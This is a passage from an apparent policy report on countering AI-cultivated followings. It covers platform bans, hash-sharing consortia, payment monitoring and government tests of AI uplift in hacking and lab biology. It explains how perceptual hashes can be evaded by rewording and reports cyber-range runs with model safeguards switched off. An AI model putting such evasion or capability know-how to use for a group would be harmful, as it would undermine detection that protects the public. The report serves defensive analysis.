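| 15 October 2020 | YouTube | Banned conspiracy theories that people had used to justify violence against individuals or groups |
| 8–11 January 2021 | Twitter | Suspended more than 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol |

### Almost three years in public

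QAnon had been public for 33 months when Twitter acted against it and for nearly three years when Facebook banned it. There had been warnings since at least June 2018, when an armed believer blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with an armoured truck. In March 2019 a man whose lawyer said he was obsessed with QAnon shot dead a New York crime boss. That May an FBI field office named QAnon in a bulletin about violent conspiracy theorists. In the summer of 2019 a Facebook researcher created an account for an invented conservative mother in North Carolina, and within days Facebook was recommending QAnon groups to the account.

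Companies did not act against QAnon sooner partly because they had rules for posts and rules for organisations, and QAnon did not clearly break either. Most individual posts were lawful, and many were just guesses about what a cryptic message meant. QAnon had no membership, and no government had listed it as a terrorist group. When Facebook acted in August 2020, it had to create a category for movements that endangered the public without meeting its definition of a dangerous organisation. The FBI later did something similar for 764.

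Politics and money probably contributed as well. QAnon's followers overwhelmingly supported the sitting president, who said on the day of Facebook's August announcement that he appreciated their support. They were also very active users, and platforms earn money from activity. The companies' internal discussions are mostly private, so it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

Some of the delay was reasonable, however. Only a few of the millions of people in those groups hurt anyone, and a ban in early 2018 would have silenced a lot of people for believing something silly. Reddit avoided this problem by enforcing its existing rules against harassment, incitement and publishing private details, and it acted almost two years before Twitter. A platform that hosts a persona's followers could do the same without taking a view on whether the persona is conscious.

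### What the removals achieved

Suspensions badly damaged Islamic State on Twitter. Berger and Heather Perez studied its English-speaking supporters from June to October 2015 and found that people who kept returning under new names lost most of their audience, because followers had to find them again each time. Maura Conway and colleagues then compared 722 accounts supporting Islamic State with 451 supporting other jihadist groups, using data from February to April 2017. Twitter suspended more than 65% of the Islamic State accounts within 70 days of their creation, but fewer than 20% of the others. The median Islamic State account had 14 followers, compared with 189 for the other groups.

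The groups differed in more than how Twitter treated them, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Islamic State was also losing its territory, which must have reduced its online support somewhat. But the gap in suspensions is too large to be an accident. Companies concentrated on the jihadist group in the news and mostly left alone the supporters of other jihadist groups that used some of the same websites. An obscure following would probably get even less attention.

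Many Islamic State supporters had moved to Telegram, a messaging service with public channels and private groups. In November 2019 Europol coordinated an operation with Telegram and eight other online services, flagging about 26,000 items, most of them on Telegram. Amarasingam, Maher and Winter later studied several hundred pro-Islamic State channels and groups on the service. They found that a 2018 Europol operation had little effect, but the 2019 one severely disrupted the network. Supporters tried smaller services, including Hoop and TamTam, which also removed them. Some ended up on Rocket.Chat, open-source software that anyone can run on their own server. The company that develops it cannot shut down those servers, just as the developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies that other people run.

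The best evidence on QAnon concerns the January 2021 suspensions. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) used a panel of more than 500,000 active users to compare people who had followed the suspended accounts with people who had not, before 6 January and after 12 January. Followers of the suspended accounts shared less misinformation afterwards, even though they were still on Twitter. The number of people in the panel who shared QAnon material fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks.

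Twitter had not suspended all of the missing 450. Many people who spread misinformation left by choice. McCabe and colleagues also warn that they can't say how much of the change was due to the suspensions. The Capitol attack happened and Trump lost his account in the same week, and either event could have led people to post less.

People who left Twitter could keep posting elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* notes that earlier research on removals had reached contradictory conclusions, but that removals can reduce harm even when the people removed gather elsewhere. The best-known study of such a move, by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites, one devoted to Trump and one to men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both became less active and attracted fewer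 newcomers, but in the Trump community the remaining users posted more and their language became more hostile. People discussed storming the Capitol on that community's new website, among other places, and the police could have read those plans because the site was public.

Removing people from a platform does little to change what they believe. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which tracked QAnon catchphrases through early 2021, found that they had almost vanished from mainstream sites. Yet the polling organisation PRRI found that the share of Americans who agreed with QAnon's core claims rose from 14% in 2021 to 23% in 2023. Agreeing with a claim in a poll is much less than joining a movement, and by then the claims had spread well beyond people who had heard of Q. The catchphrases also vanished partly because followers were disguising their allegiance. In September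 2020 a post signed Q had told them to stop using the words "Q" and "QAnon" to avoid bans.

Removals would probably have less effect on an AI-cultivated following. Suspending a QAnon influencer cuts followers off from that person's new interpretations, whereas a believer with a chatbot gets new ones every day in private. Taking down public posts should still make it harder for the following to recruit and for members to organise, but committed members would hardly notice a drop in content.

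### How hash matching works

Once one company has identified a terrorist video, others can find copies without receiving the video itself. They compare hashes, or digital fingerprints. Cropping a picture slightly is enough to defeat an ordinary hash, but a perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation that runs the technology industry's shared terrorism database, uses both kinds, and GIFCT gives PDQ as an example of the second. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, works roughly like this:

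1. Software shrinks the picture to a grey square of 64 by 64 dots.
2. It calculates 256 numbers that describe the broad pattern of light and dark, ignoring fine detail.
3. It writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the rest. The result is a string of 256 digits.
4. The company adds the string to the shared database with a label saying what the picture is.
5. Another company calculates the string for each picture its users upload and counts how many digits differ from those in the database.
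6. If no more than about 31 differ, it treats the pictures as a match and decides what to do under its own rules.

Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 of the 256 digits, as if someone had tossed a coin for each, so a difference of 31 or fewer is very unlikely by chance. Cropping, a small caption or a lower-quality copy usually changes only some of the digits. A higher threshold would catch more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

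A match shows only that two files look alike. A news report, a court exhibit and a recruitment post can contain the same frame of a beheading video. In 2017 YouTube removed many videos that activists had uploaded as evidence of war crimes in Syria, because its software couldn't distinguish them from propaganda.

### Two shared systems

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It had 44 member companies in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). Its annual report for 2024 gives the most detailed account of its hash database (GIFCT, 2025). The Tech Coalition, an industry association, has run a similar scheme for child safety, called Lantern, since 2023. Lantern's members exchange leads about suspected abuse as well as hashes. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* reports 35 participants, including OpenAI,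 and its *Lantern transparency report 2025* gives figures for the scheme's contents.

| | GIFCT database | Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Terrorism and violent extremism | Sexual exploitation of children |
| Who uses it | 24 services connected or connecting in 2024 | 35 technology and financial companies |
| Contents | About 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024 | 983,602 signals shared in 2025 |
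| What companies share | Hashes with labels | Links, hashes, keywords, AI prompts and account details |
| Test for inclusion | A listed group, an attacker's own material or certain kinds of terrorist content | A breach of the sending company's rules on child sexual exploitation |
| What happens after a match | Each company decides | Each company investigates and decides |

According to GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism*, the founders of the terrorism database chose the United Nations list of sanctioned groups because they needed a definition they could all accept. In practice this meant al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that manifestos by far-right attackers did not qualify. These manifestos also usually circulated as PDFs, which the database did not yet accept.

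In 2019, after a gunman broadcast his murders at two mosques in Christchurch, GIFCT members widened the criteria for their hash-sharing database to include material that attackers make themselves. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that members would also add manifestos and links. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), a hash must relate to a group on the UN list, to content from the perpetrator of an attack that set off GIFCT's emergency procedure, or to one of several kinds of terrorist behaviour.

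About 91% of the hashes in the database carried a behavioural label at the end of 2024, and three quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorism. Only about 2% were for a credible, imminent threat. The database is thus mainly a tool for removing existing propaganda, and few of its entries could warn anyone of an attack.

The emergency procedure is faster. When an attacker livestreams a killing, GIFCT alerts its members and they share hashes of the footage. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports 14 activations that year, up from seven in 2024. GIFCT revised the procedure in 2025, so the increase may partly reflect new rules. GIFCT's *News & Updates* lists five more activations between 18 September and 21 October 2026, in countries including Malaysia and Romania.

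Lantern exists because offenders move children from one service to another. Litton's *Announcing Lantern* describes predators who meet a child on a public forum and then switch to private chats elsewhere. In 2025, police asked Meta about a man who was sharing abuse images. Meta found what looked like a network and passed leads through Lantern to Block, a payments company. Block then identified 18 connected Cash App accounts that it would have had trouble recognising without the context from Meta. Several people were later arrested.

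Account details are the signals most likely to reveal a network like that one, but they made up only 6,941 of the signals in 2025, or about 0.7%. Links and hashes made up 96%. More signals also don't necessarily lead to more action. Companies acted against 102,082 accounts because of Lantern in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, and against 31,504 in 2025. The Tech Coalition describes the 2025 figure as a minimum, because companies report results voluntarily and in different ways. But it also says that members were sharing fewer account details than before and that some signals concerned old activity the recipients had already dealt with.

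### AI companies and harms without a named group

AI developers have started to join both schemes. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, and OpenAI is in Lantern. Membership in either scheme doesn't mean a company checks chats for signs of a following. Anthropic was also not among the services connected to the terrorism database in the 2024 report. Some GIFCT members discussed AI in a working group in 2025, but the group's published themes were terrorism and extremism.

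Lantern's AI signals still come from social media companies. There were 5,641 in 2025, up from 327 in 2024, and all were links, most often to apps that make fake nude pictures. The Tech Coalition planned a group in 2026 for AI companies to work out what they could usefully share. GASA's *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member* announces that OpenAI has also joined an alliance against fraud, so it is willing to cooperate on harms other than child abuse.

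The consortia's response to 764, the network that blackmails children into hurting themselves, is the more useful precedent. In August 2025 Lantern's members began using a label for "sadistic online exploitation", defined by cruel and coercive behaviour with a sexual element. By the end of the year they had shared 171 signals under it, 99 of them keywords or AI prompts. The label let companies share leads about people in 764 without agreeing on what 764 is.

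Governments can also list such a network as a terrorist entity. *Escape The Void* (Sivignon, 2026) reports that Canada listed 764 in December 2025. The group was by then more than four years old, so these lists are a poor way to learn about a group early.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, doubts that companies should extend their terrorism rules to these networks. Its *Beyond Extremism* argues that groups drawn together by violence itself need separate measures because they are decentralised and move quickly between platforms. ISD recommends looking for signs of ban evasion, acting against whole networks, and setting up a hub where researchers and companies can track changing codes. HSToday's *The Novel Threat of Nihilistic Violent Extremism Online* describes moderators already moving from lists of groups towards rules about behaviour. Landress (2026),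 in *Between Meme Culture and Warning Behaviour*, discusses violent-looking posts that name no group and rarely state an intention. The drawback of moving away from lists is that moderators have to guess what such posts mean.

### What could be matched in an AI-cultivated following

A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so a hash of one believer's conversation would match nobody else's. Hashing also has little track record with text of any kind. Of the 408,000 distinct items in the terrorism database, only about 200 were documents. GIFCT has since been building a restricted-access library of extremist writings, which could eventually help with longer texts.

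Reused text is more promising. Some believers pass on prompts and persona files, which two companies could compare using the overlapping eight-word runs described earlier. A 1,000-word file contains 993 such runs. Changing one word alters at most eight of them, so changing 20 words would leave at least 833 runs (84%) intact. The companies could exchange only hashes of the runs, so neither would have to hand over the file. Lantern's members already share prompts, though the Tech Coalition does not publish how many they share or how they match them.

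This kind of matching fails once the wording changes. To avoid it, QAnon's followers had to remember to stop writing "Q", but a chatbot can reword a whole file in seconds.

Companies could try classifiers for text that changes. According to the Tech Coalition, 18 of its members used them in 2025 to find written child abuse material. A classifier trained on spiral personas would probably recognise new examples quite well because their style is so uniform, but it would find everyone with such a persona, whether or not they belonged to a group. Searching for symbols would have the same problem, because people have been drawing spirals and alchemical triangles for centuries, whereas #WWG1WGA had no use outside QAnon. An emblem that a group has designed for itself would be a better candidate, and perceptual hashing would work on it.

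Berger and Morgan's method needs no text. A platform could take a dozen accounts known to maintain a persona's shared file and look at which servers they had joined and whose posts they copied. This should work fairly well on Reddit or Discord, but it would miss followers whose only contact is with the chatbot.

Even with a reliable match, the company would need permission to share it. Neither scheme's criteria cover a persona file that urges its reader to love and protect a mind it describes as imprisoned, because the file doesn't concern a listed group, glorify an attack or involve children. If a follower then killed someone and broadcast the killing, GIFCT's members could share hashes of the footage and of the attacker's manifesto. It is less clear whether the chatbot's half of the conversation would count as the attacker's own material, even though that half might be what the other followers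 had in common.

A new scheme could copy Lantern's basic rule that a company shares information about a user only after the user has broken that company's policies. A company that had banned a user for planning violence could send others the text of the persona involved and the user's account details. The other companies would look for the text and investigate only if they found a further sign of danger. Nobody would have to decide whether the group was a cult or a religion, and a following that had broken no rules would not appear in the system.

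If such a scheme also copied Lantern's membership rules, the people most likely to notice a following could not contribute to it. The Tech Coalition excludes researchers, charities, police and governments. Lopez, who surveyed the spiral personas by hand, and the Human Line Project, which collects reports from families, would first have to persuade a member company to take up their evidence. There are good reasons to limit how many people see such data, but a member could be assigned to receive outside reports. Currently, a company that receives a signal also has to act on it only if its own rules or the law require it.

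### Errors, and who checks them

Critics of shared databases fear that one company's mistake will spread to the others. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" in 2020, because a few large companies decide what counts as terrorism and smaller ones adopt those decisions with fewer staff to check them. Outsiders can't inspect the entries, so a person whose video disappears from several sites may never learn that the same entry led to each removal.

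Members of GIFCT can record whether they agree with a hash, but by the end of 2024 they had done so for only about 2% of hashes. No second company had given an opinion on the other 2.2 million or more. If a hypothetical 1% of those were wrong, there would be about 22,000 bad entries. Some may be impossible to check, because a company can delete the original video under privacy law while the hash stays in the database.

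GIFCT replies that a hash does not trigger automatic removal, that it contains no personal data, and that each member applies its own rules. It also says that the great majority of the feedback agreed with the entries. That agreement would be stronger evidence if members had reviewed a random sample, but nobody knows how they chose the 2% they reviewed. The argument that each company decides for itself is fair in principle, but a small service with two moderators will probably trust the label.

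GIFCT has accepted some of the criticism. It commissioned START, a terrorism research centre, to review the database, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* led to recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT committed to carry out during 2025. Companies still run GIFCT. Its *Governance* describes a board made up of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, with Discord and Twitch elected for 2026. Outsiders have only advised, and a GIFCT membership list names six governments but only three people from civil society. GIFCT announced a new advisory council in November 2026.

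The Tech Coalition points to similar safeguards. Lantern's members must label each signal, complete yearly training and investigate before they act. BSR, an outside consultancy, has reviewed the scheme's effects on human rights. Members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, but some deletions were routine because signals expire, so the total isn't a count of errors.

Closer checking is possible. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles hashes of child abuse images, has a trained person look at every image before adding its hash to the list. IWF's *All-time hash data* reports that its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, more than all the distinct items in the terrorism database. Their task is easier in one respect, because an image of child abuse is illegal regardless of who posts it or why. A persona file is much harder to judge, because the same text could belong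 to someone planning an attack, a lonely person who likes how it sounds or a researcher studying both. A reviewer would have to look at how each account had used it.

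## What financial records can reveal

Payment records can connect people who have never exchanged a message. If forty strangers send money to the same person every month, that person's bank may have all forty names, even if their only other contact is with a chatbot. But a bank seldom learns why people send money, and it normally has to tell the authorities only when it suspects a crime.

### How a suspicious activity report arises

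A suspicious activity report is a report that a bank or payment firm must file with the state when a transaction looks linked to crime. It usually comes about like this:

1. The firm's software compares each payment with fixed rules and with the customer's past behaviour, and raises an alert if something doesn't fit.
2. An employee looks at the account and may ask the customer for an explanation. Most alerts end here.
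3. If the employee still suspects a crime, the firm writes a report. It must not tell the customer.
4. The report goes to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects such reports. The American one is FinCEN, the French one Tracfin and the Australian one AUSTRAC.
5. Analysts compare the report with others and with police or tax records, and pass on what looks important.

American investigators can also search the reports directly. According to the House Judiciary Committee (2025), thousands of federal, state and local officials can do so through a programme called FinCEN Query, and about 27,000 federal officials can download the data to their own agencies' systems. A detective in one state could therefore find a report that a bank in another state filed about a suspect. But American firms file several million reports a year, so the detective would need a reason to look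 up that suspect's name.

### Why small donations escape notice

In August 2020 the Danish financial intelligence unit examined three far-right groups. Supporters of the largest, a neo-Nazi organisation that published its bank details, typically gave the equivalent of $16 to $80 a month. The case appears in *Ethnically or Racially Motivated Terrorism Financing* (2021), a report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

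American banks have long had to report suspicious transactions only if they involve at least $5,000, although they may report smaller ones. A lower limit would not have helped much in the Danish case, because giving $40 to a group that the state has not banned is not a crime. Similarly, if 200 followers of a persona each paid $20 a month, they would raise $48,000 a year, but each payment would look like a video subscription to the follower's bank.

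The recipient's bank might notice the total. But if the money came through a crowdfunding website, the bank might see only one monthly payment from that website. The website's operator knows what the campaign is for, but often has no duty to report anything. FATF's *Crowdfunding for Terrorism Financing* (2023) surveyed 40 governments. About nine did not apply their money-laundering rules to crowdfunding, and another 18 applied them only to certain services, such as selling shares. Only four covered both investments and donations.

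### How an online movement pools money

| Method | How it works | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding campaign | Many people give small sums through a website or a link on social media | Whether the organiser spends the money as promised |
| Subscription | Supporters pay a fixed sum every month, often in return for videos or posts | Whether they are paying for entertainment or for a cause |
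| Cryptocurrency donation | Supporters send digital money to a published address, called a wallet | Who owns the wallets, unless an exchange has checked their identity |
| New cryptocurrency | Supporters buy a coin linked to the cause, and its creator can later sell coins for ordinary money | Whether buyers believe in the cause or want a profit |

Movements combine these methods. AUSTRAC examined 104 far-right channels on the video site BitChute and found that 49 linked to the subscription service Patreon and 31 let viewers send tips by online transfer or cryptocurrency. Followers of a persona could also share one paid chatbot account or rented server, in which case only one member's card would show the expense.

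Most cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger, so anyone can follow payments from wallet to wallet without asking a bank. Privacy coins such as Monero hide much of this information. In 2021, an Australian neo-Nazi leader who was raising money for legal fees asked supporters for Monero and told them how to buy it.

### The indicators and the cases behind them

Financial monitoring worked in one French case. An e-money company reported suspicious activity involving prepaid vouchers, which people could buy anonymously and convert into cryptocurrency. Tracfin investigated and uncovered a scheme that had collected €250,000 from 63 donors in ten months to help female members of Islamic State escape from detention camps in Syria. A court convicted eight people. But the donors had given an average of almost €4,000, by an unusual method, for members of a banned organisation. A following that collected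 subscriptions for a lawful project would have none of these features.

In another French case, a firm reported a man's payments to gun shops only after the media had covered his arrest for terrorist conspiracy. Tracfin then found card payments and cheques totalling about €1,860. After the Christchurch attack in 2019, investigators learned that the gunman had donated to far-right groups in Europe, with messages such as "keep up the good work". FATF concludes that attacks by self-funded individuals produce few or no warning signs in the financial system and most of the useful information emerges afterwards. FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) repeats this and considers the earlier findings on financing still largely valid.

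Even a full record of payments may not prove what they were for. In Finland, the head of a charity collected almost €400,000 between 2014 and 2016 and carried donated cash to Syria. Many donors did not know that anything was wrong. Prosecutors dropped the terrorism charges, but a court convicted him of aggravated money laundering and other offences.

For crowdfunding, FATF's long lists of indicators include a vague purpose, instructions to split payments across several websites, fast cash withdrawals and a campaign page that disappears once the money is in. The 2025 list adds customers who urgently dispose of their belongings, empty their accounts or life insurance, or buy chemicals, firearms or survival equipment. Some of this behavior usually has an innocent explanation. Someone who sells their furniture, closes a savings account and buys a tent could be preparing for an attack, but is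 much more likely to be planning a long walking holiday.

These lists are based on experience, and nobody appears to have tested them properly. The crowdfunding study drew on the 40 questionnaires, published research and discussions with experts. The far-right study used 31 questionnaires and 37 case studies. Neither describes a comparison with ordinary customers, which would be needed to find out how often an indicator flags an innocent person. FATF warns that a single indicator is not clear evidence of terrorist financing. It keeps a separate list of far-right indicators confidential, which makes them harder to evade but prevents outsiders from checking them.

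### Truth Terminal and its coin

Truth Terminal, an AI-run account on X, attracted real money in 2024. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reports that the account's creator, Andy Ayrey, trained the underlying chatbot on conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Many of the account's posts preached the "Gospel of Goatse", a joke religion based on an obscene internet picture. Its followers were not a violent group, and many buyers of the GOAT coin were probably speculators.

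Truth Terminal's money came from several sources. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent the account $50,000 in bitcoin (Arkham, 2024). On 10 October somebody else created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, which Truth Terminal endorsed in its posts. The coin soon had a market value of $450 million, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. An outsider also gave the account's wallet nearly two million GOAT. A fund manager invested in the coin told Unchained that its holders had increased from 4,000 to 40,000.

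The $450 million was the price of one coin, roughly 45 cents, multiplied by the number of coins, about a billion, rather than a fund the chatbot could spend. At that price, the wallet's coins were worth a little under $900,000, or about 0.2% of the total. Most buyers' money went to whoever sold them the coins.

It was also unclear to buyers who was in charge. Arkham described Truth Terminal as an autonomous participant in the market, but Blockworks reported that Ayrey approved its posts before they appeared. GOAT lost half its value in a day when a typing error made people suspect that a human was writing the posts (Hoang, 2024, *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven 'Terminal of Truths'*). Ayrey blamed the error on the model's limitations, and the price partly recovered.

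The evidence about the wallet points to human control. Ayrey was planning to move it to another custodian, and Unchained reported on the chatbot's stated wish for its own wallet, which suggests it didn't already control one. Ayrey later privately sold some of Truth Terminal's Fartcoin, another joke currency, on condition that the buyers held the coins responsibly (Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*).

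A financial analyst watching the public ledger would have seen a large gift from one wallet, a donation of newly created coins, and then purchases by tens of thousands of mostly unnamed wallets. By also reading the posts, the analyst could have found several of FATF's warning signs, including a vague cause and a reliance on cryptocurrency. The ledger would not have shown that the religion was a joke or that Ayrey was approving the posts. It records which wallet authorised a payment, but not whether a person or a program made the decision.

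### Telling a dangerous following from a fan club

The four patterns below are proposals. FATF lists versions of those about goods and savings, but no published study has tested any of the four on AI-centred groups.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | What would make it more worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Members buy controlled chemicals, weapon parts or laboratory equipment | Farming, hunting or a hobby | Different members buy items that fit together, and one account repays them all |
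| Members rent a large amount of computing capacity | Research, or keeping a retired persona running | The cost far exceeds their declared income, or they rent it under other people's names |
| Members send money to a wallet described as an AI's own | Speculation, art or a joke | Nobody will say who controls the wallet, and the money pays for things that the donors don't know about |
| Members give up their savings | Religious giving, or a family emergency | Several do so within weeks, for the same recipient |

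A bank would have trouble applying even these. A card record usually shows the shop and the total but not the goods, so a kilogram of a chemical from a large online retailer looks the same as a bookshelf. The retailer knows what it sold, and a cloud company knows how much computing it rented out, but neither knows what the customer's friends have bought. A bank can more easily see a customer giving up savings, which would have been a useful sign in the case of Aum Shinrikyo, because the group grew rich partly on its members' property.

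The cheapest dangerous projects might not show up in financial records. James, who wanted to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, spent only $900 on a computer. A bank could do more if someone else supplied the context, as Meta did for the payments company Block. With a chat log containing a threat and a wallet address, an investigator could trace specific payments, which is far easier than looking for strange donations among millions of customers.

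### Canada's frozen accounts

In early 2022, truck drivers and other opponents of Covid rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. On 14 February the Canadian government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since Parliament passed it in 1988, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). *Emergency! The Federal Court of Appeal and the Emergencies Act Decision* (2026) explains that an economic order then required banks to freeze the accounts of "designated persons". The police gave banks names, and the banks froze about 280 accounts without needing a court order.

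A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal test for declaring an emergency, but the courts disagreed. Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the government had invoked the Emergencies Act unreasonably, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling two years later (Mach (2026), in *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*). The appeal judges also found that the account freezes and the sharing of financial information had breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. Schmitz (2026), in *FCA rejects Ottawa’s ‘expansive’ view of cabinet authority*, noted that the case might still go to the Supreme Court.

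Mosley had also objected to how the measures worked. Canadian Lawyer reports that the police needed only a "bare belief" about a person, not reasonable grounds. The measures applied nationwide, although less intrusive ones were available. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association accepted that the police had to clear the blockades but argued that existing laws were enough, according to National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach*.

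Freezing the accounts of an AI-cultivated following would raise the same difficulty, and it would be more serious because the members might not have even blocked a street. A freeze could also leave them unable to pay rent.

### Searching payments for political words

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, federal agencies wanted American banks' help in finding suspects and preventing further violence. The searches involved were disputed, and the people they affected might never learn of them. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024) alleges that federal law enforcement used search terms such as "MAGA" and "TRUMP", and treated purchases of religious texts or firearms as signs of extremism. Fox News reported that FinCEN emailed banks a link to terms compiled by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism,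 and that the committee's documents showed no time limit on the searches.

An important part of the dispute is how much pressure the agencies put on banks. In a letter to FinCEN, the House Judiciary Committee (2024) wrote that federal law enforcement "directed" banks to search their customers' transactions. Orrick's *House Committee report finds broad financial surveillance by federal government* (2024), a law firm's summary of the committee's findings, more mildly describes agencies "encouraging" banks to provide data. The committee was investigating a Democratic administration and chose which documents to emphasise, so its account needs some caution. But the concern was not only partisan. The civil liberties site Papers, Please! accepted the committee's description of close cooperation between banks and government, and published an email in which FinCEN had forwarded one bank's list of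 vendors at airports, stations and bus stops around Washington.

AUSTRAC used a similar method with better-chosen terms. It took key terms from earlier intelligence and public sources, matched them to financial data, and found hundreds of transactions between Australians and American far-right groups. It also identified ten Australians who had sent money to recruiters for two extremist groups. A recruiter's name is a much narrower search term than a presidential candidate's slogan, though FATF does not report how many unrelated payments the search returned.

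An investigator could run the same kind of search for a persona's name. An unusual name would produce fewer accidental matches than "TRUMP", but most of the people found would probably have paid for a subscription, a T-shirt or a share of a server. Searching only for payments to a recipient already linked to a specific threat would expose fewer of these people, but it would miss any following whose members had not yet threatened anyone.

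## Tests of what AI lets a small group do

An official who has found a following, and perhaps traced its payments, still has to decide how much harm its members could do. Officials usually judge this by what the members studied, how much money they have, and whether their earlier plans worked. An official using this method would see little threat in thirty believers with no technical training who once failed to break into a company's computers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the official could badly underestimate them as hackers and somewhat underestimate them as recruiters, but would probably be right about their prospects in a biology laboratory, at least with the models of mid-2025.

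### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that a model has to break into by itself. Its hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike in earlier ranges, testers left no weak route in for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

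| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. At a rate of 78%, it would still have had about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.78 multiplied by itself 12 times). Even then, two independent attempts, together costing less than $350, would produce at least one success 95% of the time.

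Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice in a real company. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly what an intruder with an existing foothold would have. But they had no internet access, and AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

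A separate test by the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, used challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed most of them.

The most important of these conditions for a following is the absence of safeguards. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals only to approved security professionals, and a spiritual group hostile to a data centre is unlikely to be approved. Its members could use an open-weight model instead. AISI points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that the developer can't reverse its release.

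Open-weight models are weaker, though perhaps not for long. According to The Decoder, AISI found that they were about seven months behind the best closed models on The Last Ones, an earlier and poorly defended range. If the same lag applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model would solve it around the middle of 2027, but that forecast is weak because it relies on results from one easy network.

Real attacks have changed less than the test results have. In September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI favoured attackers, but nobody had yet observed a surge in attacks to match the surge in software fixes (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it linked partly to cheap open models. It added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses,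 and that their tools gave them only capabilities a typical attacker would already have (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

That is somewhat reassuring about professional criminals, but less so about a group of believers who have never attacked anything, because an ordinary attack would be a new ability for them.

### Laboratory biology

The result in biology was much less alarming, even though AI models had done very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But good written answers may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

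*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

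Three of the five tasks formed a core series modelling how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

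Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with AI got further at almost every intermediate step the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Those models therefore probably gave a modest benefit, though they may have given none, and a tenfold benefit is very unlikely.

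The main comparison is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result therefore doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help.

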